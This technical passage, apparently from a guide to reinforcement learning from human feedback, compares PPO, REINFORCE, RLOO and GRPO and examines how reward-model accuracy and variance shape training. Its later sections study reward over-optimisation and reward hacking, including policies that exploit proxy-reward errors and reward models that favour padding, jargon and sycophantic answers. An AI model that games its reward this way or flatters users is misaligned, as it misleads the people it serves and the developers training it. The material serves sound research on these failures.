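where R is the reward model's score minus the answer's KL penalty, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which the weights have to move to make the answer more likely. The baseline b can simply be the average reward so far. An answer that beats the baseline becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely.

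REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses a better baseline. The policy writes k answers to each prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other k − 1. This accounts for the prompt's difficulty without a value model. Leaving out the value model saves memory, but the policy has to generate more answers per prompt.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that PPO solves problems that language models mostly don't have. In games and robotics, a policy often starts random, its updates vary wildly and a bad step can ruin it. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. In their experiments, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss, and turning it off slightly improved training. Relying entirely on real outcomes (λ = 1) worked better than any setting that used the value model's predictions more.

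They also compared the finished policies, using reward models trained on human labels and GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives win rates against written summaries for the first task and against the preferred answers in Anthropic's dialogue dataset for the other two.

| Algorithm | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
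| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The dialogue results probably make PPO look worse than it is. With Llama, the PPO policy's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE and about 60 for RLOO. That looks like a training run that went wrong, and better tuning might have fixed it. The three-point difference between PPO and REINFORCE on summaries is more believable. Even so, the results are good evidence that the simpler algorithms are enough for training against a reward model, and they have the practical advantage of being harder to get wrong.

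RLOO also did better than expert iteration with the same number of answers per prompt. Averaged over the three tasks, RLOO won 61.3% of comparisons with two answers, against 56.1% for expert iteration, and 61.9% with four, against 59.5%. When the researchers added random noise to the scores, RLOO's training reward fell less than expert iteration's, probably because noise can easily change which answer scores highest, and expert iteration trains only on that answer.

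### GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, sums up the idea as "let a question's other answers be the baseline". The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the advantage of answer i is

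A_i = (r_i − average of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. GRPO also usually adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation is the main difference from RLOO, and it matters a lot with a learned reward model. The table shows the advantages for two prompts with four answers each.

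| Rewards | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2.00, 0.67, −0.67, −2.00 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.20, 0.07, −0.07, −0.20 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

RLOO makes an update ten times smaller for the second prompt, while GRPO treats both prompts alike. If the rewards come from checking mathematical answers, this can be useful. A group with one correct answer and 15 wrong ones has a low standard deviation, and the single success is worth learning from. A reward model's small gaps, however, may be mostly noise, and GRPO turns them into full-sized updates. (How widely a reward model spreads its scores also affects how fast other algorithms learn.)

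A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Lambert shows that its advantages are then the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor, k/(k − 1) for k answers. Dr. GRPO also corrects a length bias. Standard GRPO averages the loss within each answer, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer. As a result, long bad answers are penalized less per token than short bad answers.

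*GOPO* (2026) instead discards the size of the scores and keeps only the ranking of the answers in each group, on the grounds that a model trained on comparisons is more reliable about the order of answers than about the gaps between their scores. On tasks with no checkable answer, its policies reached higher training rewards than GRPO's, but a higher training reward doesn't necessarily mean better answers.

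Other recent changes address clipping in very large models that write long answers. PPO and GRPO clip each token separately, so a rare but important token, such as a key step in an argument, can lose its gradient just as the policy starts to use it. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) calculates one ratio for the whole answer, adjusted for length. Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) limits the ratio but lets every token contribute to the update. Lambert notes that both methods come from organisations training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and are prone to numerical problems. Both methods probably matter less when training a small policy on short answers.

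### Which algorithms developers use now

GRPO became popular through mathematics and code, where a program checks the answer. DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V3 and for its reasoning model R1. In October 2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* described GRPO and its variants as a standard part of training after pretraining. GRPO works with any source of scores, including a checking program, a language model that grades answers against a list of criteria, or a reward model trained on preferences. The paper uses a preference reward model as the main reward for open-ended tasks, where no program can verify the answer.

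The change is less complete for reward models than for verified rewards. In February 2026, *GOPO* described GRPO as less explored with learned reward models and said that the most common alignment methods often still used PPO. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, a survey from July 2026, calls PPO the principal algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback and praises it as simple and reliable. A month later, *RRC* called it complex and often unstable. Both descriptions are fair, because PPO is simpler than the algorithms it replaced but more complicated than GRPO. Researchers also still use PPO to compare reward models, as in the 2025 experiment with 17 reward models. These papers describe research practice, and companies may train their largest models differently.

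For a new project, RLOO or GRPO without its division by the standard deviation of the rewards seems a sensible first choice. Neither needs a value model, and both make small updates when score gaps are small. PPO is worth the extra work mainly when different parts of an answer need different amounts of credit, because only the value model can assign those amounts from a single final score.

The KL penalty has also become less common. Lambert says that many developers who train reasoning models turn it off. That is easier to justify when a program checks the answers, because the check still works when a correct solution looks unusual. Turning off the penalty is riskier with a learned reward model, which becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the kind of answers it was trained on.

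Some developers now replace the standard reward model with a generative one, which writes out a judgement. PPO and GRPO need a numerical reward, and *RRC* describes a common way to get one. The generative model compares the new answer with a fixed reference answer, and the probability that it prefers the new one is the reward. The choice of reference matters because if nearly every answer from the policy beats it, the rewards are all close to 1 and give little information about which answer is best.

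## Why a more accurate reward model helps reranking more reliably than PPO

Reranking and PPO can use the same reward model. In experiments, a more accurate one usually improves reranking, but its effect on PPO is small and hard to predict. Part of the reason is that reranking uses only the order of the scores, while PPO also uses the gaps between them. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, doesn't take those gaps into account.

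### One policy with four reward models

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the same four reward models for reranking and PPO. Their policy was Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2. They trained one reward model with 13 billion parameters and one with 70 billion on each of two datasets: UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 preference pairs, and a mixture of about 260,000 pairs that added human labels, votes from Stack Exchange and mathematics data.

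For reranking, they sampled 16 answers per prompt and had all four reward models choose from the same answers, so only the scores differed. For PPO, they trained the policy on UltraFeedback's prompts with each reward model in turn. They also tested each reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16, gain over SFT | PPO, average score (SFT: 56.8) |
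|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 61.8 |

More data or more parameters improved the reward model on RewardBench and in reranking. With PPO, only the 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback produced a better policy than the smallest and least accurate reward model did, and the gain was 0.6 points.

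The gains from reranking and PPO aren't directly comparable. The reranking scores cover only eight benchmarks that require long answers, where the SFT model averages about 51, while the PPO scores cover 11 benchmarks, including a multiple-choice knowledge test that preference training hardly changes. Comparing results on the same benchmark is more useful, so the next table gives accuracy on GSM8K's math problems and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

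| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-16 | GSM8K, PPO | AlpacaEval 2, best-of-16 | AlpacaEval 2, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 46.0% | 46.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 53.0% | 20.5% | 26.1% |
| 13B, mixture | 60.5% | 51.0% | 22.3% | 25.7% |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 67.0% | 58.0% | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| 70B, mixture | 67.5% | 51.5% | 19.0% | 31.6% |

Reranking gained more on mathematics, and PPO gained more on chat. The choice of reward model also affected PPO, but the reranking results didn't predict which reward model would work best for it. The 70B mixture model was the best at choosing mathematics answers, yet it added little on mathematics when used for PPO. On AlpacaEval 2, it gave the best PPO result despite being the worst for reranking.

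With only four reward models, some of this could be chance. The results were similar with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, where replacing an 8B reward model with a 70B one raised the average score from 64.9 to 65.8. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that the bigger reward model "increased some benchmarks but not others, and not reliably". He also called the PPO models "extremely yappy", so their AlpacaEval scores probably overstate their quality.

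### What mattered more than the reward model

Ivison and colleagues concluded that preference data mattered most, followed by the training algorithm, the reward model and finally the prompts used in PPO. They trained the same policy with DPO on each of 14 datasets. The average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model, so some datasets made the policy worse. UltraFeedback produced the highest score, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare anonymous chatbots, produced the lowest. Training on these votes reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1.

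Datasets that rate separate aspects of an answer did well for their size. HelpSteer, with 9,270 human-rated pairs, gave an average of 58.0, almost the same as the 58.1 from Anthropic's dataset of 158,530 pairs.

The researchers also tested whether the labels or the answers made UltraFeedback so effective. They built three subsets of 10,000 prompts, with answers from only the strongest, middling or weakest models in its pool. Policies trained on these subsets averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. Training on GPT-4's choices between weak answers therefore improved the policy about as much as training on its choices between strong ones. The subsets and gains were small, but the result is encouraging for anyone who can afford a strong labeller and has only mediocre answers for it to judge.

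The algorithm mattered less than the data, with PPO beating DPO by only 0.7 points on average. The choice of prompts barely changed overall scores but could greatly affect a specific task. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO with a 70B reward model on questions from GSM8K's training set, without needing worked solutions, accuracy on the GSM8K test rose from 46% to 62%. Reranking with a 70B reward model reached about 67%, but it needs 16 samples for every question.

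Targeted prompts helped only when the reward model was good enough. The 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse mathematics results with mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback's own prompts, probably because its training data included too few similar problems for it to score the answers well. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mix also slightly lowered the overall average with all four reward models. Targeted prompts therefore make sense for a specific purpose, once a developer has checked that the reward model can score the answers accurately.

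### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Malik and colleagues tested many more reward models for RewardBench 2, the benchmark in which a reward model picks the correct answer out of four. They used 113 of them to choose among 16 answers from Tülu 3 8B SFT, a newer policy based on Llama 3.1, and measured the results on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, code, instruction-following, chat, reasoning and factual questions. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with its average reranking result, so the scores account for about three quarters of the variation in reranking results.

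This is a strong relationship, partly because the reward models ranged widely in quality. Predicting which of two good reward models is better would be harder. Scores on the benchmark's factuality questions were the best predictor overall, and scores on its mathematics questions were especially good at predicting results on mathematics and code.

Reward model accuracy seems to help PPO up to a point and then make little difference. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy with 17 reward models and compared the best checkpoints on nine tasks. The SFT model averaged 54.1, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. The worst reward models led to worse policies. But among the reward models suited to the policy, those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed about as well as the DPO version.

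Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. These reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model, while the policy started from Tülu 3 8B SFT. Both starting models share a base model and tokenizer, so they differ only in how Meta and the Tülu researchers fine-tuned that base model. Reducing the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues left out reward models with other tokenizers because they are complicated to use in PPO, so their experiment doesn't show what happens with a different model family.

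The reason for this effect is unclear. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model they started from. This bias could encourage a policy to imitate another model's style, but it seems too weak to explain such a large drop, since PPO mostly compares the policy's answers with each other. A mismatch isn't always harmful, as Zhu and colleagues improved OpenChat 3.5 with a reward model that started from Llama 2's chat model. I would treat a shared starting point as a sensible default rather than a requirement.

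A benchmark can also measure accuracy on the wrong set of answers. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested nine popular reward models, most of them near the top of RewardBench. Each reward model scored 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers paired the top-scoring answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one, trained a separate policy on each reward model's pairs with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users.

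Users rated five of the nine policies above the original model and four slightly below it. Among these reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. Accuracy on a separate set of Chatbot Arena votes predicted the final ratings much better. The correlation was highest, at 0.80, when the accuracy measure gave most weight to the kinds of prompt on which a reward model was weakest, perhaps because training can exploit any weak spot.

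DPO uses only which answer scored higher, so the size of the gap between scores can't explain these results. RewardBench measured a different kind of accuracy from the one that mattered to Chatbot Arena users. Malik and colleagues suspect that developers had also begun to tune their reward models to RewardBench.

### Reward variance

Even perfect accuracy on the right answers says nothing about the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied those gaps through reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the answers a policy is likely to give. For a prompt x and a policy π,

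reward variance = E[(r(x, y) − r̄)²],

where y is an answer sampled from π and r̄ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. It also equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two sampled answers.

If the reward model gives almost the same score to every answer the policy is likely to produce, every advantage is close to zero and PPO hardly changes the policy. The objective is nearly flat around the current policy, so its gradient provides little information about how to improve it.

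Razin and colleagues prove a limit on how fast training can go. Let V be the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start, and let t be the time training needs to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount. Then

t ≥ c × V^(−1/3),

where c depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its weights. Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the learned one. It is only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

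For any starting policy, there is provably a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward as slowly as you like, and an almost entirely inaccurate one that raises it quickly. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good answer and puts nearly all the others in the wrong order. These proofs assume exact gradients and tiny steps. The proof comparing the two reward models also assumes that each possible answer has its own adjustable parameter, whereas in a real language model all answers share the same weights.

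Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C equally often, and their true qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0. Three reward models score them as follows.

| | Wide gaps | Narrow gaps | Wide gaps, B and C swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Score of B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Score of C | 0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |
| Reward variance | 0.167 | 0.0003 | 0.187 |
| Average true quality, best-of-4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
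| Average true quality, one gradient step | 0.555 | 0.502 | 0.547 |

The last row shows the result of one exact gradient step of size 1 on the answers' logits, without a KL penalty, from a starting quality of 0.5. The reward models with wide and narrow gaps rank the answers identically, so best-of-4 returns the same answers with either one. But the gradient step raises quality by 0.055 with wide gaps and only 0.002 with narrow ones. The reward model that puts B and C in the wrong order is the worst of the three for reranking, yet the gradient step with it raises quality about 20 times as much as with the perfectly accurate model with narrow gaps.

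Narrow gaps between scores also change the policy that training produces if the KL penalty stays the same. With β = 0.05, the ideal policy gives A only 47% of the time under the narrow scores, but almost always under either set of wide scores.

In this example, multiplying the narrow gaps by 25 would solve the problem completely. Rescaling works less well in practice because training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. When the gaps are small, much of that estimate can be noise, and multiplying the scores amplifies the noise too. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments, and it didn't change the trends.

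Many PPO implementations, including the one Ivison and colleagues used, already rescale the advantages in each batch. This helps if the gaps between a reward model's scores are narrow on every prompt, but not if they are wide on some prompts and narrow on others. GRPO rescales the advantages separately for each prompt, so it would largely remove this difference between prompts, but it could also amplify noise.

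### Why best-of-N needs only the ranking

Narrow gaps between scores don't affect best-of-N, because they leave the order unchanged. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-N at every N. Such a model always picks the best of the sampled answers, so no method that returns one of those samples can do better.

If developers select answers by rank, narrow gaps between reward scores also don't affect which answers expert iteration or DPO trains on. But both methods then train the policy, so a perfect ranking doesn't guarantee a perfect result.

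Unless a reward model is perfect, its average accuracy doesn't fully predict how much it will help, even in reranking. A reward model that orders 75% of pairs correctly can choose worse answers than one that orders 70% correctly if its mistakes are concentrated among the top answers. This may partly explain why the 13B mixture model in Ivison and colleagues' study had the highest RewardBench score but improved reranking less than either 70B model did.

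### Experiments on reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested their theory on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using RLOO instead of PPO to save computation. They treated the scores of ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixes of answers. They constructed a sixth artificially by dividing ArmoRM's scores by a thousand on half of the prompts, which kept the ranking perfect but removed most of the variance on those prompts.

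The artificial model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate learned models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on some learned models' scores worked better than training on ArmoRM's directly, because those models scored the policy's answers further apart. They lost this lead with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner and in some cases could fall.

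After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial model, which was designed to have perfect accuracy and very low variance. In four repeats with smaller policies or other settings, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was only 0.26 to 0.41. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain, at 0.94 in the main experiment and at least 0.73 in three of the repeats. The experiments show convincingly that low variance can slow training, but not that variance is a better measure than accuracy for ordinary reward models.

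High variance isn't enough either. Among four public reward models tested, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, but it ordered only 64 to 68% of the policies' answers correctly. Training with it raised its own score the most, but the true reward rose no more than with other reward models.

The best reward model also depended on the policy. For a Llama 3.2 policy with 1 billion parameters, it was one with a RewardBench score of 74.5, ahead of two that scored around 90. For Pythia 1B, a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 came narrowly first, which is further evidence that the reward model and policy can come from different families. (Razin and colleagues used RLOO for these tests too, and a repeat with GRPO also found that the best choice varied.)

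The same reward model's scores can vary much more for one version of a policy than for another. The reward model that worked best for the Llama 3.2 policy had a variance of 0.60 for a version that Razin and colleagues had only fine-tuned on example answers, but 0.30 for Meta's finished chat version. The true reward rose by 0.32 for the fine-tuned version and 0.10 for the chat version. The chat version probably gives more uniform answers, and may also have less room to improve. A developer running PPO on a well-trained chat model can expect smaller gains and may need a reward model that makes finer distinctions.

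### Reward models trained on other models' answers

Pukdee and colleagues' theory predicts that a reward model trained on a mixed pool of other models' answers will learn smaller reward gaps between the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues' five learned reward models allow a direct test of this. To train them, Razin and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback's answers with the policy's own on some share of the prompts and used ArmoRM to label all the pairs.

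| Prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |

Of the five reward models, the one trained only on other models' answers looks best when tested on UltraFeedback. But on the policy's own answers, it is the least accurate, and its rewards have half the variance of those from the model trained only on the policy's answers. The lower accuracy hurts both reranking and PPO, and the smaller gaps between rewards also hurt PPO.

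Using the policy's own answers for half of the prompts produced about three quarters of the possible increase in variance and barely reduced accuracy on UltraFeedback. When a stronger model does the labelling, this change is inexpensive because the number of labels stays the same and the policy can generate the new answers itself.

Supervised fine-tuning can solve part of the problem. In one repeat, Razin and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, which made its answers more like those in the dataset. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback's answers then had almost the same variance as the one trained only on the policy's (0.746 against 0.755). It was still far less accurate on the policy's answers (56.7% against 70.2%), so fine-tuning on the dataset does not replace labelling the policy's own answers.

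Before a long PPO run, it is worth sampling about ten answers from the policy to each of a few hundred prompts and having the labeller compare some of them. This shows whether the reward model agrees with the labeller on these answers, and how much its scores differ on each prompt. If it agrees well but its scores are close together on many prompts, reranking or expert iteration is probably a better use of the reward model than PPO.

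## Over-optimisation and biases inherited from the labeller

A reward model's score can be wrong because the model mispredicts what the labeller would prefer (a prediction error) or because it correctly predicts a preference that people don't share (a labeller bias). Suppose the reward model gives a rambling answer a high score because long answers usually won in its training data. If GPT-4, the labeller, would rate the answer poorly, this is a prediction error, and having GPT-4 label the answer would expose it. If GPT-4 would rate the answer highly but readers wouldn't, this is a labeller bias, and more labels from GPT-4 would only reinforce the reward model's mistake.

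Reranking and reinforcement learning both favour answers with high scores, so they also favour answers that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call the learned score the proxy reward. The gold reward is the judgement that this score approximates. Over-optimisation means raising the proxy reward so far that the gold reward levels off or falls.

### Gao and colleagues' scaling laws

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy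 with best-of-N or PPO while tracking the gold score. Because the gold model's scores counted as the truth, the experiment measured only the proxies' prediction errors. Gao and colleagues list labeller bias as a separate problem that their setting leaves out.

The gold reward rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward best:

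best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. In both formulas, a larger b means over-optimisation sets in sooner. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

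The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and the gain there is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and the gain there is b·e^(a/b − 1).

As an illustration, suppose a = 1 for both methods, with b = 0.2 for best-of-N and 0.4 for reinforcement learning. Best-of-N then peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 or an N of about 1,400, with a gain of 1.25. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of 20, with a gain of 1.8. If b were a quarter smaller for each method, the best-of-N peak would move out by a third, to d = 3.3, while the reinforcement learning peak would move to d = 10.3, a KL divergence of 106. A small error in estimating b therefore makes a forecast of when to stop PPO very wrong.

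Larger reward models had a smaller b, so developers could optimise against them for longer. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did barely better than guessing. Using four times as many labels improved results, but training for four passes over the same labels was no better than training for one. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

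### Why equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, and it over-optimised at a larger divergence. The two methods use divergence differently, so we cannot conclude that PPO is safer at the same divergence.

Best-of-N reaches a KL divergence of only about 10 even at N = 60,000. PPO's changes accumulate from one update to the next, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this change is unrelated to reward. Suppose the SFT model begins half of its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly". If PPO drifts until every answer begins with "Sure", the KL divergence rises by 0.69 but neither reward changes. A small, targeted change can also alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

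Proxy reward is a fairer basis than KL divergence for comparing best-of-N and PPO, since both methods maximise it directly. The two methods look much more alike when compared this way. At first, PPO needs a higher proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaks higher. Because the methods differ more when compared by KL divergence, developers can't use the KL divergence at which best-of-N's gold reward peaks as the limit for PPO.

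### How many labels a KL budget needs

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain from any policy is at most

σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning resembles that for best-of-N. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the labels can at best identify the top answer among the relevant ones, and the best of n normal draws grows only as √(2 log n). Once K exceeds the logarithm of the number of relevant labelled answers, the labels can't support any further gain. Ten times as many labels justify raising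 the KL limit by only about 2.3.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then tuned N for each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The peak gain rose almost linearly with √log M, where M is the number of labels. On that line, going from 600 labels to 10,000 adds about as much as going from 10,000 to 280,000. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted almost equally well, but it also implies steeply diminishing returns. They tested reranking and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates KL-regularised reinforcement learning, but not PPO, so the rule is better supported for reranking than for PPO.

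### Label noise in AlpacaFarm

Inconsistent labels make over-optimisation worse. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of labels for answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy. The first set came from crowdworkers. The second came from 13 simulated annotators, built from three OpenAI models with different prompts, and the researchers reversed 25% of these labels at random. The third came from a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature zero.

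The researchers then optimised progressively harder against each reward model, using more PPO steps or a larger N in best-of-N sampling. Win rates rose and then fell with human labels and with the noisy simulated ones. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the results with human labels.

Dubois and colleagues think the reason is that GPT-4's labels were more consistent. They found that one judgement disagreed with the majority of three others 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy pool and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt.

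Random reversals leave the labeller's preferred answer ahead on average, but they weaken the evidence. If a labeller prefers answer A 90% of the time, reversing a quarter of its labels reduces this to 70%, and the score gap that best fits the labels shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85. With the same number of labels, the reward model's errors are larger relative to the real differences, so best-of-N with a large N is more likely to pick an answer that the model overrates. In a separate best-of-N test, the researchers reversed 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels, and win rates eventually fell only at 25% and above. Variety among the 13 annotators was not enough to cause a fall without reversals.

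Over-optimisation can happen without label noise, because small reward models and limited data also produce prediction errors. Gao and colleagues' gold model was perfectly consistent, yet the gold reward still fell. Optimising further against the reward model trained on GPT-4's labels might have produced a fall too.

The same GPT-4 prompt supplied the training labels and judged the policies, so this evaluation couldn't reveal any of GPT-4's biases. When people judged instead, the PPO policy trained on GPT-4's labels had a win rate of 50%, compared with 44% for the SFT model and 55% for the policy trained on human labels. GPT-4's consistency was useful, but it probably didn't make up for the differences between its preferences and people's.

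### Why the tails of the error matter

Prediction errors always waste some of the optimisation, but they don't always make the policy worse. That depends on how often extreme errors occur.

Suppose the quality of a policy's answers follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model's score is quality plus an independent error. In one case, the error is also standard normal. In the other, the reward model scores 999 answers out of 1,000 exactly right and gives the remaining one a huge bonus of widely varying size. The table shows the average quality of the answer that best-of-N picks.

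| N | Normal error | Rare, huge error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The reward model with rare errors is better up to N = 100, and it would also look nearly perfect on a test of ordinary accuracy. But 10,000 samples almost always include several answers that it wrongly gives a bonus. Reranking selects the one with the biggest bonus, and its quality is no better than average. With normally distributed errors, an answer usually needs both good quality and a favourable error to score very high, so quality keeps rising as N grows.

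Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* two general results about errors in a proxy reward. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the original policy while being no better than it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise quality indefinitely.

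A policy can raise its average reward by about c, however large t is, by producing answers with a reward error of t on a small share of occasions, c/t. When the errors are heavy-tailed, the KL divergence approaches zero as t grows, so a KL limit alone does not prevent this over-optimisation.

Real reward models seem safer than this. Kwa and colleagues found that Starling-RM-7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama 2 chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strange token sequences with very high scores. The best one was so unlikely that producing it 1% of the time would add more than 13 to the KL divergence, and it would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But they measured the tails of the scores, since nobody can observe the errors directly, and they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

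Gao and colleagues' results support that doubt. If the reward model's errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold reward would never fall. They think it fell mainly because the policy's answers moved away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where extra length helps.

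*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a related measure that limits how much extreme rewards can influence the policy. It proves that, under certain limits on the tails, this keeps the reward bounded at a fixed divergence.

### Length, lists and flattery

A reward model that predicted the labeller perfectly would still inherit its biases. In Dubois and colleagues' data, simulated annotators preferred the longer answer 64% of the time and humans 62%. Simulated annotators preferred answers with lists 63% of the time and humans 69%. Training amplified the preference for length. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters, and those from a PPO policy trained on human labels averaged 683 after 40 steps.

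Longer answers may contain more useful information, so these figures don't establish a bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of features such as length by rewriting answers to increase one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They tested four reward models and three large language models acting as judges, and compared the models' choices with the majority vote of three people.

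Across five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They preferred the padded answer 60.1% of the time and the answer with a list or similar structure 89.5% of the time. The reward models' preference for structure was mostly harmless, because people also preferred structured answers and disagreed with the reward models on only about 15% of those pairs. The reward models did worst on vague answers and unnecessary jargon, disagreeing with people more than half the time. The language models preferred the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

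Some of these biases start as small imbalances in the training labels. In a sample from the four reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn to use jargon as a shortcut even from a pattern this weak. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

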